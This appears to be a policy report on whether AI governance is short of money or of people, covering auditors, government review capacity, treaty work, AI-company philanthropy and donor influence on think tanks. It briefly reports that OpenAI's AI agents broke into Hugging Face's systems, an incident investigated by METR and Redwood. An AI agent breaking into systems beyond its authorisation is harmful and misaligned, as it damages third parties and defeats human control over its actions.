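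Demand for outside evaluators was already rising. Dario Amodei had pledged to embed them at Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a register of evaluators (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). The state aims to certify verifiers by 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 also calls for independent auditors.

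AI auditing has few specialists. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes "a handful of small third-party groups", such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, most of them non-profits. If each of the six signatories needed ten full-time auditors, they would need 60 people, but ten is a guess because nobody has settled what an audit should include. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole and monitor them continuously, which would probably take more people than testing a model before release. Parts of that proposal would need years of investment before anyone could carry them out.

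Audits also need compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Stan, METR's inquiry into the attack used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. The same amount would fund two think-tank researchers for a year.

The best reason to doubt a lasting shortage of auditors is that their customers are rich. AI companies can easily afford 60 salaries, and large audit firms can retrain staff. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*) heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that already sells accredited AI assurance. Other firms could follow before the California and Illinois deadlines, particularly if companies sign long contracts.

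More auditors would help check, for example, whether a company follows its own written procedures, but judging whether an AI system is safe is harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that testing becomes less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of AI systems that work together, and called the situation "a mess". Krywko also warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

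If they are right, hiring 60 more auditors would mostly produce more reports based on weak tests. The shortage is more likely to be in research on better tests and common standards. Auditors' customers have less reason to fund that research, because a better test also helps competitors whose auditors can use it. Philanthropists have started to fund related work. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

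### Expertise inside governments

Under a June 2026 executive order, American officials can spend up to a month checking a new frontier model for national security dangers before its release, if the developer agrees to take part (Newsday, 2026). A month is too short to hire specialists, so the government needs them in place before a model arrives.

Suppose six developers each submit four models a year, and each review occupies eight specialists for a month. The 24 reviews would need an average of 16 full-time specialists, and a month when three models arrived together would need 24. If a serious review took 20 specialists, the average would rise to 40.

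CAISI, the American AI institute, has a reported budget of $10 million, which would pay for 50 people at $200,000 each and leave nothing for compute. It could probably manage the lighter reviews, but the heavier ones would take up most of its staff, leaving few people to write standards or advise diplomats on the incident channel with China.

Budgets are a poor substitute for a headcount, though. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces also employ people who understand AI, but they don't publish how many. Developers may submit fewer than 24 models, since the reviews are voluntary. Governments can also get expertise from think tanks, outside evaluators and each other. UK AISI also pays outsiders through its Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants. It puts total support at £27 million, including money from partners. But the grants are for technical alignment, so they won't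 give ministers more advisers on regulation.

Borrowing expertise works better for running tests than for deciding what to do about the results. An official who has to tell a company that its evidence is inadequate needs to understand that evidence, and can't safely rely on an evaluator the company pays. The shortage therefore looks real in Washington and less severe in London. Philanthropists can help with fellowships and secondments, but only governments can fix their own low pay or slow hiring.

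### Research outside the United States, Britain and China

The Finnish foreign ministry told Jefferson Public Radio that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Most of these countries will have to decide which foreign models their hospitals and ministries may use. Those decisions depend on local law, languages and budgets, which a researcher in London may know little about. Local knowledge would also help with work like GovAI's comparison of data centre costs in the United States and the Emirates, for which someone in Abu Dhabi could have asked local builders for prices.

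No published count covers only researchers outside the three leading countries. If they made up a fifth of the 500 people in the 2025 estimate, there would be 100 of them, or three or four for each country that supported the joint statement. They are probably spread much less evenly than that, because Brussels and Canada already have sizeable groups. Coefficient's 2026 call on AI and global health could fund policy work in poorer countries, but it covered only one part of AI policy.

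Many of these countries may not need much research of their own. Turobov and colleagues report that the OECD's AI principles influence policy in more than 70 countries. Smaller states often copy safety rules for cars and medicines from larger ones. A country with no frontier developer gains little from writing its own standard for testing frontier models when it can translate a good foreign one.

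Copying is a poor option for a country that controls something other countries need. The Netherlands has to decide which buyers may have its chip-making machines, and Taiwan has to decide what its factories will disclose about the chips they sell. An American think tank might advise them well, but it would see the question mainly from Washington's point of view. A donor should therefore start with a short list of decisions that particular countries face, because a general programme for "the rest of the world" could spend years producing national AI strategies that have no effect.

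Language is another reason for caution, because people who compile English-language lists of AI safety groups can easily miss a law faculty in São Paulo or a ministry's research office in Seoul. Before paying for a new centre, a funder could spend a few weeks asking local officials who already advises them.

### Law and institutions for a future agreement

Engineers can build a device that detects a forbidden training run, but the parties to an agreement still need rules on who may order an inspection, how to punish an inspector who leaks a company's secrets, and what one side may do if the other refuses entry.

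They would also need a way to change the agreement. Suppose two countries limit unapproved training runs to 10²⁵ operations, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a developer could use an eighth of that compute, without approval, to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations when the limit was set. If the two governments needed a new treaty for each revision, the limit would probably stay out of date. They could let an expert committee lower it, but either government might refuse to be bound by a vote it could lose.

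Most research at the specialist think tanks is about domestic rules, so few people there work on these questions. In July 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for an initiative on international cooperation at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative*. That amount would employ one researcher for about 18 months.

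Turobov and colleagues give a reason to doubt the gap. They find that the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD have compatible approaches and offer "ready mechanisms" for cooperation on AI. However, cooperation in the areas they recommend, such as farming and healthcare, would not require any state to limit its most advanced AI. China belongs to neither NATO nor the OECD, so those two bodies would be unlikely to host an agreement with it.

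A stronger objection is that the world has many international lawyers, and experts on nuclear inspections or chemical weapons already know how states set up inspectorates and settle disputes. These experts could learn the basics of AI training in months, and they don't need chips or a laboratory. No government has set a date for an AI treaty, so a draft written now could also be obsolete before governments need it.

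The gap is real, but a team of about five people could fill it cheaply by keeping draft clauses up to date, getting criticism from engineers and Chinese lawyers, and maintaining a list of arms control experts willing to help at short notice. Only a sudden negotiation would justify a much larger group, and the team could use the list to assemble one quickly.

### Does attention to extreme risks leave present harms short of research?

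Some researchers in the tradition of AI Now and DAIR argue that talk of future catastrophes draws money and attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as unfair decisions about benefits or intrusive monitoring at work. Evidence from large grants supports part of this argument. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out Tailwind proposals that don't directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. It also expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building, about ten times what the ten foundations in Humanity AI have promised per year, on average, for their work on AI and society.

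People who work on extreme risks can reply that their work and research on present harms mostly have different donors. If Coefficient closed its AI programme, its donors would be more likely to spend the money on other catastrophic risks or on global health than on a study of benefits software. Present harms also have victims who can complain, sue or speak to a journalist, and many countries already have regulators for discrimination and privacy. Nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened, and after one happens it may be too late for lawsuits or regulators to help.

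The reply is persuasive about donations but less so about people's time. A lawyer who joins a treaty project can't spend the same year on algorithms in welfare offices, and a legislature has limited time for AI bills. But some research serves both purposes. California legislators put testing requirements in both a bill against discriminatory AI decisions and a bill on catastrophic events. Research on how to choose auditors and what records they may see could have helped with either bill.

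The size of Resolution's grant can't show that research on present harms or verification is short of staff. For example, a city that has to decide by next spring whether to renew its benefits software may need one capable auditor for three months. If it can't find one in time, it has a shortage, even if foundations have promised millions for the subject.

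## Is the shortage one of money or of people?

AI governance is short of money for some jobs and of people for others. GovAI rejects more than 99% of applications for its fellowships, while Coefficient Giving has complained that it sees too few promising founders. Shares in AI companies could bring in far more money than today's think tanks can use, but in December 2026 most of that money had only been promised or was still tied up in shares, and much of it will probably go to other causes.

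### The money that may come

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives a price of $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press report on KSL puts the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that each founder owns about $20 billion of equity.

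Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at listing, into a Public Benefit Fund. The plan needs stockholders' approval, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. The fund would be a company owned outright by Anthropic, which would control the shares until it gave them away. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but a company like this has no such duty. Anthropic had not explained how the fund would be governed when it announced the plan in October.

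Anthropic employees can pledge shares too, and the company adds shares of its own. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that about half of employees take part and that the company could add three shares for each one an early hire gave. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held shares and share rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its name for work on the risks of AI, without setting a time frame. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year (WTOP, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026).

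| Donor | Amount | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledge |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at the listing price | Plan, announced subject to stockholders' approval |
| Anthropic employees | Up to $60 billion, on an estimate from before the listing | Pledges and shares, many of them locked |
| OpenAI Foundation, long term | $25 billion | Commitment with no time frame |
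| OpenAI Foundation, previous eight months | Up to $1 billion | Approved grants, several hundred million dollars of them paid |

The last row comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), and the estimate for employees comes from the wealth magazine Spear's. The rows can't be added up, because the same dollar may appear in one row as a commitment and in another as a grant.

### From a pledge to a salary

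Suppose an Anthropic engineer pledges 2,500 shares, worth about $207,500 at the listing price, or enough to pay for roughly one year of a think-tank researcher. The engineer can't transfer most of the shares until spring 2027. The engineer gets a tax deduction as soon as the shares are in a donor-advised fund, but can wait years before recommending a grant. If a think tank receives the money in January 2028 and takes six months to hire, it will spend the last of it in mid-2029. The amount could also change a lot, because it depends on the share price until somebody sells the shares.

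The lock-up explains part of the delay. Mint reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that they have to schedule sales in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes no later than 180 days after the prospectus, around mid-May 2027.

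The founders have less reason to wait. Each planned to sell a little over 3.3 million shares at the listing, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. If they all did, together they raised almost $2 billion before tax. But shortly before the listing, charity consultants said that AI founders had made only a handful of major gifts (Mint).

### How much might arrive each year?

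*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gives the most widely quoted estimate, that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year in intended giving. Ransohoff heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe. *The Economist*'s figure of $430 billion, which Spear's quotes, is a total for the Anthropic and OpenAI listings, so it isn't comparable with her yearly estimate.

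Ransohoff's result depends heavily on how quickly donors give. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that she assumes a rate of around 10% a year, while rich people in the two earlier waves of new fortunes gave about 1–1.5%. If the rest of her calculation is right, those rates would reduce the $37 billion to $3.7–5.6 billion. The contributor thinks her estimate could also be far too low.

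The OpenAI Foundation has started slowly, pledging $1 billion in a year, or 0.6% of what it owned at the end of 2025. Donor-advised funds pay out faster, averaging about a quarter of their assets each year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, $60 billion in employees' accounts would pay out $15 billion in the first year, though individual account holders don't have to give at the average rate.

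Most of the money will probably go to causes other than AI governance. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, Anthropic's examples for its fund are large donations to traditional non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers affected by AI. The company expects to keep much of its AI safety research in-house. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Research on treaties isn't lobbying, but cautious fund managers might still avoid a think tank that testifies on bills.

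The OpenAI Foundation gives priority to medical research. Its AI resilience programme covers model safety, young users and defences against biological threats (Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026)). In October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 community, arts and journalism groups (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). Other causes are also seeking AI money. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank focused on global poverty, argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively.

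Even a small share could greatly expand the field of AI governance. One percent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, about 31 times what GovAI spent in 2025. At the lower giving rates, 1% would be $37–56 million, or three to five times GovAI's spending.

### Could the field spend it?

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend well within a given time. A donor with $370 million could spend about $23 million to double the yearly budgets of GovAI and LawAI and match IAPS's main grant. A second set of 12 Track 2 dialogues would cost up to $7 million a year, and a cluster for testing verification equipment would cost perhaps $50 million. That would leave about $290 million.

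Even this list probably overstates how fast think tanks can expand. GovAI plans to add only four to nine researchers in 2026. At $200,000 each, they would cost $0.8–1.8 million a year.

At the same cost per person, $370 million would employ 1,850 people, compared with the 500 full-time staff that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in non-technical AI safety. If that workforce grew by 30% a year, adding 1,850 people would take about six years. Donors could spend the money sooner by buying hardware, paying much higher salaries or funding work that few people now consider part of the field.

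If only $37–56 million arrived, the field could probably use most of it within a year or two, especially if some went to chips and test equipment. How much donors give will therefore partly determine whether people or money will be scarcer in 2028.

### How people enter the field

GovAI's three-month fellowship is one of the main training routes. Fellows each do a supervised research project, attend seminars and meet people who might later hire them. GovAI had 74 full-time fellows in 2025, or 81 by its talent team's count, and planned for about 100 in 2026.

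GovAI chose its 81 fellows from 18,000 applications, an acceptance rate of about 0.45%. In 2024 it chose about 36 from 9,700, or 0.37%. The number of places more than doubled in one year, but applications nearly doubled too, so the acceptance rate hardly improved.

These rates don't measure how much talent GovAI turned away. Some people may apply to more than one cohort, and AI tools have made applications easier to write. If 2% of the 18,000 applications came from people who could have done the work well, there were 360 such applications for 81 places. If it was 0.5%, there were 90, and GovAI had room for nearly all of them.

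About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. A field of 500 people needs 150 new people to grow by 30% in a year. At GovAI's rate, 100 fellows a year would supply about 60 of them, or 40%. Some of those 60 would have found such jobs without the fellowship, since GovAI picks applicants who are already promising.

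GovAI also offers researchers one-year positions as Research Scholars. It supported 15 scholars in 2025 and planned for 18–20 in 2026. Three former scholars moved into more permanent jobs at GovAI in 2025, and others went to the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

A shorter option is a part-time online course, which 16 people completed in 2025. GovAI planned a round in autumn 2026 for congressional staff, US executive branch staff and think-tank researchers. The course may be an efficient use of money, because officials can apply what they learn in their current jobs.

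LawAI offers seasonal fellowships for lawyers, and RAND has trained people in technology policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress, two American non-profits, place people with technical knowledge in government offices. Universities offer deeper training, but a doctorate takes at least three or four years.

### What money can't buy quickly

New researchers need experienced people to help them choose good questions and catch their mistakes. Suppose a field has 50 senior researchers, each of whom can train two people at a time, and training takes two years. The field can then train only 50 people a year, even if donors offer to pay for 500. Some trainees will eventually become supervisors, so early spending on training lets the field train more people later.

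GovAI's growth shows how much depends on a few leaders. It took on 11 Research Scholars in 2025 and ended the year with a research team of 17. Luca Righetti joined early in 2025, started the team that studies how people could misuse AI, and then moved to more hands-on work on biosecurity. John Halstead, a former scholar, took over. Without somebody like Halstead, GovAI might have had to stop or delay that team's work.

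The shortage extends beyond researchers. GovAI describes an "urgent demand" for people in operations, communications, management and similar jobs, and created a fellowship track for them in 2026. This gap should be easier to close with money than the shortage of researchers, because people can move from other fields. An events manager from a medical charity, for example, already knows most of the job and can learn enough about AI governance in a few months.

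AI companies compete for the same people and can usually pay more. Suppose a think tank has 20 researchers who cost $150,000 each, and a company offers one of them $400,000. If the think tank matches the offer and raises everyone else's pay to the same level, its yearly bill goes from $3 million to $8 million without adding a researcher. GovAI alumni who join these companies may do useful work there, but they can no longer give regulators advice from outside the industry.

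Anthropic's listing could send some people the other way, from the company to think tanks. Employees who have just become rich could afford to work for a think-tank salary, though owning the shares would give them a conflict of interest.

Some government work also requires a security clearance. In the United States, an employer normally has to sponsor the application, the applicant usually has to be a citizen, and the background check can take many months. An engineer in California who is a Chinese citizen might be the best person to explain a network tap to both sides in a Track 2 dialogue, but could not read American intelligence on hidden data centres.

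Rare combinations of skills are even harder to find. Suppose one in 50 of GovAI's 18,000 applicants understands AI chips, one in 50 speaks good Chinese and one in 20 knows arms control. If these skills were unrelated, about seven applicants would have the first two (18,000 ÷ 2,500), and fewer than one would have all three. A donor would do better to hire three people who can work together, or pay a chip engineer to spend two years learning Chinese.

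New organisations need time as well. GovAI completed its first audit only in 2025, when it was about nine years old. Well-connected founders can get money within weeks, as Resolution's did, but part of Resolution's grant still depends on successful hiring.

### Are there good projects without money?

Coefficient raised the standard for its governance call in 2024, when its staff could not keep up with the applications. This is the best evidence that good projects go unfunded, and it suggests that the cause is a shortage of grantmakers rather than money.

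Small groups working on AI's effects on society may simply need more money. In the European AI & Society Fund's 2023 survey, which is now old, some groups feared they would have to shrink. They already had staff and projects, and groups like that can use more money immediately.

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that non-profits have the talent to use AI wealth, because 1.8 million American non-profits already spend about $600 billion in donations a year. The forum post *the third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* adds that American philanthropy grew by $30 billion in one recent year, so another $50 billion should not be hard to spend. Both arguments work for charity as a whole but are much weaker for verification, because other charities' capacity to spend more doesn't help anybody find engineers who can break into a sealed server.

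### Are there good grants that nobody has proposed?

The main evidence for a shortage of projects also comes from Coefficient, whose governance team leader has blamed the field's gaps on a lack of promising applications. Project Tailwind supports that account, because a funder rarely recruits founders if it already has many excellent proposals.

Other people expect the same problem across philanthropy. Ransohoff asks whether there are $50 billion worth of projects that would appeal to these donors, and warns that they won't spend the money if there aren't. Another forum post, *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, argues that billions are coming and "we’re not ready for it". Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

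Grantmakers can be wrong about whether talent is scarce, because they judge projects by their own priorities. Coefficient might reject a capable group in Brazil that studies software in welfare offices and still report a lack of good applicants. It also prefers people with a track record, so it could conclude that capable people are scarce when only established ones are.

The two positions are compatible if they describe different people. A 25-year-old with a politics degree faces hundreds of competitors for a fellowship, and more money for places and supervisors would help. There may be only a few people in the world who can lead a hardware laboratory or run a dialogue with Beijing, and each will probably find several interested funders. Some mid-career lawyers and engineers could do the work but won't leave a secure job for a one-year grant. Longer grants might attract them, so an apparent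 shortage of people in this group can be due to a shortage of money.

### Which numbers would settle it?

Funders and think tanks already have most of the information needed to tell which shortage is worse. Funders know which proposals they rejected and why. Think tanks know how long their vacancies last, who turns down their offers and how much of each grant remains unspent.

| What the records might show | Most likely shortage |
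|---|---|
| Many rejected proposals were good enough, vacancies fill quickly and grantees spend their budgets | Money |
| Few rejected proposals were good enough, vacancies stay open and grantees have money left over | People |
| Many proposals were good enough, but the funder itself has money left over | Grantmakers |

To measure the first item, a funder could give outside reviewers 100 old applications without telling them which ones succeeded. If the reviewers wanted to fund 20 of the rejected projects, the funder could check whether those applicants had found money elsewhere, because a project that another donor paid for a month later would not be evidence of a shortage.

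Unfilled jobs also don't necessarily show a shortage of people. A job can stay open because nobody is qualified, because the salary is too low or because the employer requires staff to work in central London. To test this, a think tank could advertise the same job for three months at a higher salary, or let the successful candidate work from another city. If good candidates then applied, more money or a more flexible employer would solve the problem.

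The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could answer part of the question from the curves its recommenders already draw, which show how much they value each additional dollar. SFF was short of money if that value was still high when the budget ran out, and short of good uses for money if the value had already fallen close to zero.

GovAI unintentionally began a similar test when it more than doubled its fellowship in 2025. By the end of 2026, it can see what share of the larger group still works in AI governance a year later. A share close to the usual 60% would suggest that GovAI had been rejecting capable people for lack of places. A much lower share would suggest that it had already been taking most of the best candidates, or that the extra fellows couldn't find jobs. It could tell which only by asking the fellows who left.

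## Can research be independent of the people who pay for it?

A think tank can often publish findings that its donors dislike, but it can rarely work for long on subjects that no donor will fund. In AI governance, some donors own shares in AI companies, one funder supplies most of the money, and the largest funders agree closely on which problems matter. Each of these conditions can distort research even if no donor gives researchers instructions.

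### Donors with shares in AI companies

Several of the field's main donors helped finance Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Anthropic's founders and employees may soon give more than any of these donors.

Suppose a founder owns $20 billion of shares in a company and has pledged to give 80% of them to charity. A think tank then proposes a rule that would cut the company's value by 10%. Of the $2 billion lost, the founder would bear $400 million and charities $1.6 billion. The pledge reduces the founder's financial interest in the company, but it also gives charities one. $1.6 billion is more than 130 times what GovAI spent in 2025, and a think tank's director can work out how much potential funding the rule would remove.

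Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood's funder, Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to greatly increase philanthropy. Redwood's position is also awkward because Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in OpenAI's rival. That doesn't show that Redwood's work was biased, and readers can compare its account with METR's investigation of the same attack.

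A donor can also change a field without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest researchers whose views already suit it and doesn't interfere in their work. In a field of ten researchers, five might favour strict rules for AI companies and five might oppose them. If a company paid for each opponent to hire two like-minded assistants, opponents would go from half of the field to three-quarters.

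Companies can also pay for good research on causes of a problem other than their own products and practices. Coca-Cola funded studies of the link between obesity and a lack of exercise, which is real but draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies have similarly encouraged research on how users behave rather than on how the companies design their products. An AI company could do this by funding many studies of criminals who misuse chatbots but no studies of its own safety procedures.

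### How much depends on one funder?

Coefficient provided about 74% of the $541 million that the seven funders listed earlier gave to AI safety in 2025. If the forecasts in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* are right, Coefficient's giving will more than double in 2026, but its share will fall to about 57% because giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation will grow faster. These totals cover all AI safety work, so they are only a rough guide to governance funding.

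The forum post *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that the best test of funding concentration is how much grantees rely on a funder. Few think tanks publish enough information for anyone to apply this test, and the estimates below depend on generous assumptions.

| Organisation | Largest known source | Estimated share | Weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | US federal agencies | 71% of revenue, fiscal 2025 | Combines many agencies with separate budgets |
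| GovAI | Coefficient Giving | 37% of 2025 spending | Assumes GovAI spent all $4.4 million of its known recent grants that year and received no others |
| IAPS | Good Ventures | 69% of spending | Assumes 40 staff at LawAI's cost per person; a smaller staff would mean a higher share |
| LawAI | Donors using the National Philanthropic Trust | 91% of listed grants, 2021–2024 | The trust may have passed on money from one donor or from many |

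General support doesn't remove this dependence. GovAI could spend its $3.0 million of general support from Coefficient on any study it liked, but it would still have to ask for the next grant. A think tank that gets two-thirds of its income from one funder would probably have to lay off most of its staff if it lost that funder, and its researchers know this when they choose what to write about.

### Two funders that changed their plans

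Coefficient Giving accepted proposals until 6 February 2026 for AI tools that make forecasts or help people reason. It planned to award $8–10 million in total, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down the fund behind this call for proposals. It promised to finish evaluating those it had received but expected to support fewer than planned. The fund closed on 30 March.

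Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its fund for advanced AI. But a forecaster who works on public health now has a reason to propose a project on AI instead, even if nobody at Coefficient suggests it.

The MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, left nuclear policy more slowly. It gave the field roughly $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year, and reportedly estimated that it supplied about 45% of philanthropic money for non-governmental work on nuclear issues. It decided to leave in 2021 because, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, a review had found that the programme would not meet its ambitious goals in time. In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association, an American group that works on nuclear weapons policy, called the decision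 a blow.

MacArthur spent about $30 million more as it closed its nuclear programme. It gave $12.8 million in flexible grants to ten organisations it considered essential to the field. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), nearly half of the ten found some replacement money before the programme ended in 2024, but most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because funding was short, although recruiting them had been one of the programme's aims.

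The evaluators interviewed 68 people, but MacArthur commissioned the evaluation and had funded many of them. Other accounts also describe real but partial damage. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that nuclear security had the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

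When a funder that provides 45% of a field's money leaves, the others have to give about 1.8 times as much to replace it (100 ÷ 55). If Coefficient had left AI safety in 2025, the other six funders would have had to give almost four times as much. On the 2026 forecasts they would have to give 2.3 times as much, still a larger increase than the nuclear funders faced. AI safety has a better chance of attracting new donors, but many of them would have made their money from AI companies.

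Funders need to be able to leave, though. Some people in philanthropy thought MacArthur was right to leave, because decades of grants had achieved too little. A foundation that promised never to close a programme would eventually pay for work that had stopped being useful. The grantees' more reasonable complaint is about notice, and MacArthur's own staff concluded that a foundation should plan the end of a programme from the start.

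### When funders agree with one another

A second funder protects researchers only if it sometimes disagrees with the first. Suppose five funders each reject 80% of proposals. If they judged independently, about a third of proposals would be rejected by all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If they used the same criteria and made the same choices, 80% would be rejected by all five, as many as with a single funder.

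The main funders of work on advanced AI are less varied than their number suggests. Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) all prioritise catastrophic risks, and some fund the same organisations. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated could apply to Humanity AI or a public research council, but would have trouble getting a job at most specialist think tanks. Someone with private doubts may decide not to publish them.

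SFF's method reduces the problem a little, because one enthusiastic recommender can fund a project that the others dislike. But Tallinn and SFF choose the recommenders, and a project that appeals to none of them gets no funding.

### The critics' case

Critics describe a network in which the same few donors pay for the research, the think tank that presents it to Congress and the adviser who reads it in a senator's office. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The critics' first charge was that these fellows steer politicians towards speculative catastrophes and away from discrimination, fraud and other harms that AI already causes.

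Their second charge was that the policies the network favoured, such as licences for the most powerful models, would help companies that can afford to comply. Some of those companies had ties to the donors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar accusation from the right, claiming that Anthropic was spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups.

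Defenders can point to positions that would cost the donors money. Tallinn wants speed limits and veto committees for AI development, which would restrict the company he invested in. In 2024, non-profits funded by this network backed SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. GovAI's researchers have also criticised some companies' safety policies.

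These examples are good evidence against the idea that donors fund governance research to protect their shares. They are weaker evidence about who would benefit, since a rule can be expensive for a large company but hurt a smaller one more. They also don't rebut the first charge, because all of these positions concern extreme risks.

The first charge partly describes what Coefficient openly says it funds. Whether that is a fault depends on how likely the catastrophes are, and knowing who the donor is doesn't settle that. A reasonable objection is that legislators may take the views of a think tank, a university and a fellow for three separate opinions. Legislators could ask who pays each of them. Good Ventures and SFF publish most of their grants, so an aide could find many of the links in an afternoon.

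Opponents of strict regulation also have conflicts of interest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 authors, urged governments to base AI rules on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

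Some organisations have rules to limit donors' influence. IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, accepts corporate money but treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company can't pay for a particular programme. *Regulating Reality* (2025) describes this rule in an employee's declaration of interests. The rule makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable report, but it can't prevent industrial selection, because companies can still choose which organisations to support.

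### Evidence from other fields

Research on company donations gives the clearest measurements. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) used American records from 2003–2016 to compare grants from large companies' foundations with public comments on proposed federal rules. It tested whether a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company soon after receiving the company's money. To account for shared interests, it compared each pair of non-profit and company with itself in other years.

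When a company had given a non-profit a grant in the previous year, the two were 76% more likely to both comment (for example, an 8.8% chance instead of 5%). The non-profit's comments also resembled the company's more closely than other comments did, especially in the year after a grant. The agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment when a recent grantee had commented too.

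The researchers give two possible explanations. Non-profits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may find non-profits that already agree with them and pay just when a rule is under discussion. One grantee told The Gazette that nobody had "leveraged" him, which fits the second explanation, though people don't always notice what influences them. Either way, officials who don't know about the grant can mistake the non-profit's comment for independent support.

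In medicine and nutrition, researchers can compare the results of studies with different sponsors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review in which nutrition studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry money to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Governance papers seldom have results as clear as a drug trial's, so bias in them would be harder to measure and easier to deny.

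Choices of method can have the same effect as choices of topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study with Meta in which people who left Facebook before the 2020 election were 2.6% less likely to vote for Trump. The p-value was 0.015, but correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, and the study treated the result as not significant. The correction was defensible on its own, but Meta's researchers had used a looser standard, accepting p-values below 0.1, in earlier research on the benefits of the company's platform. Risk estimates like Righetti's also depend on such choices, which is a good reason to publish every assumption.

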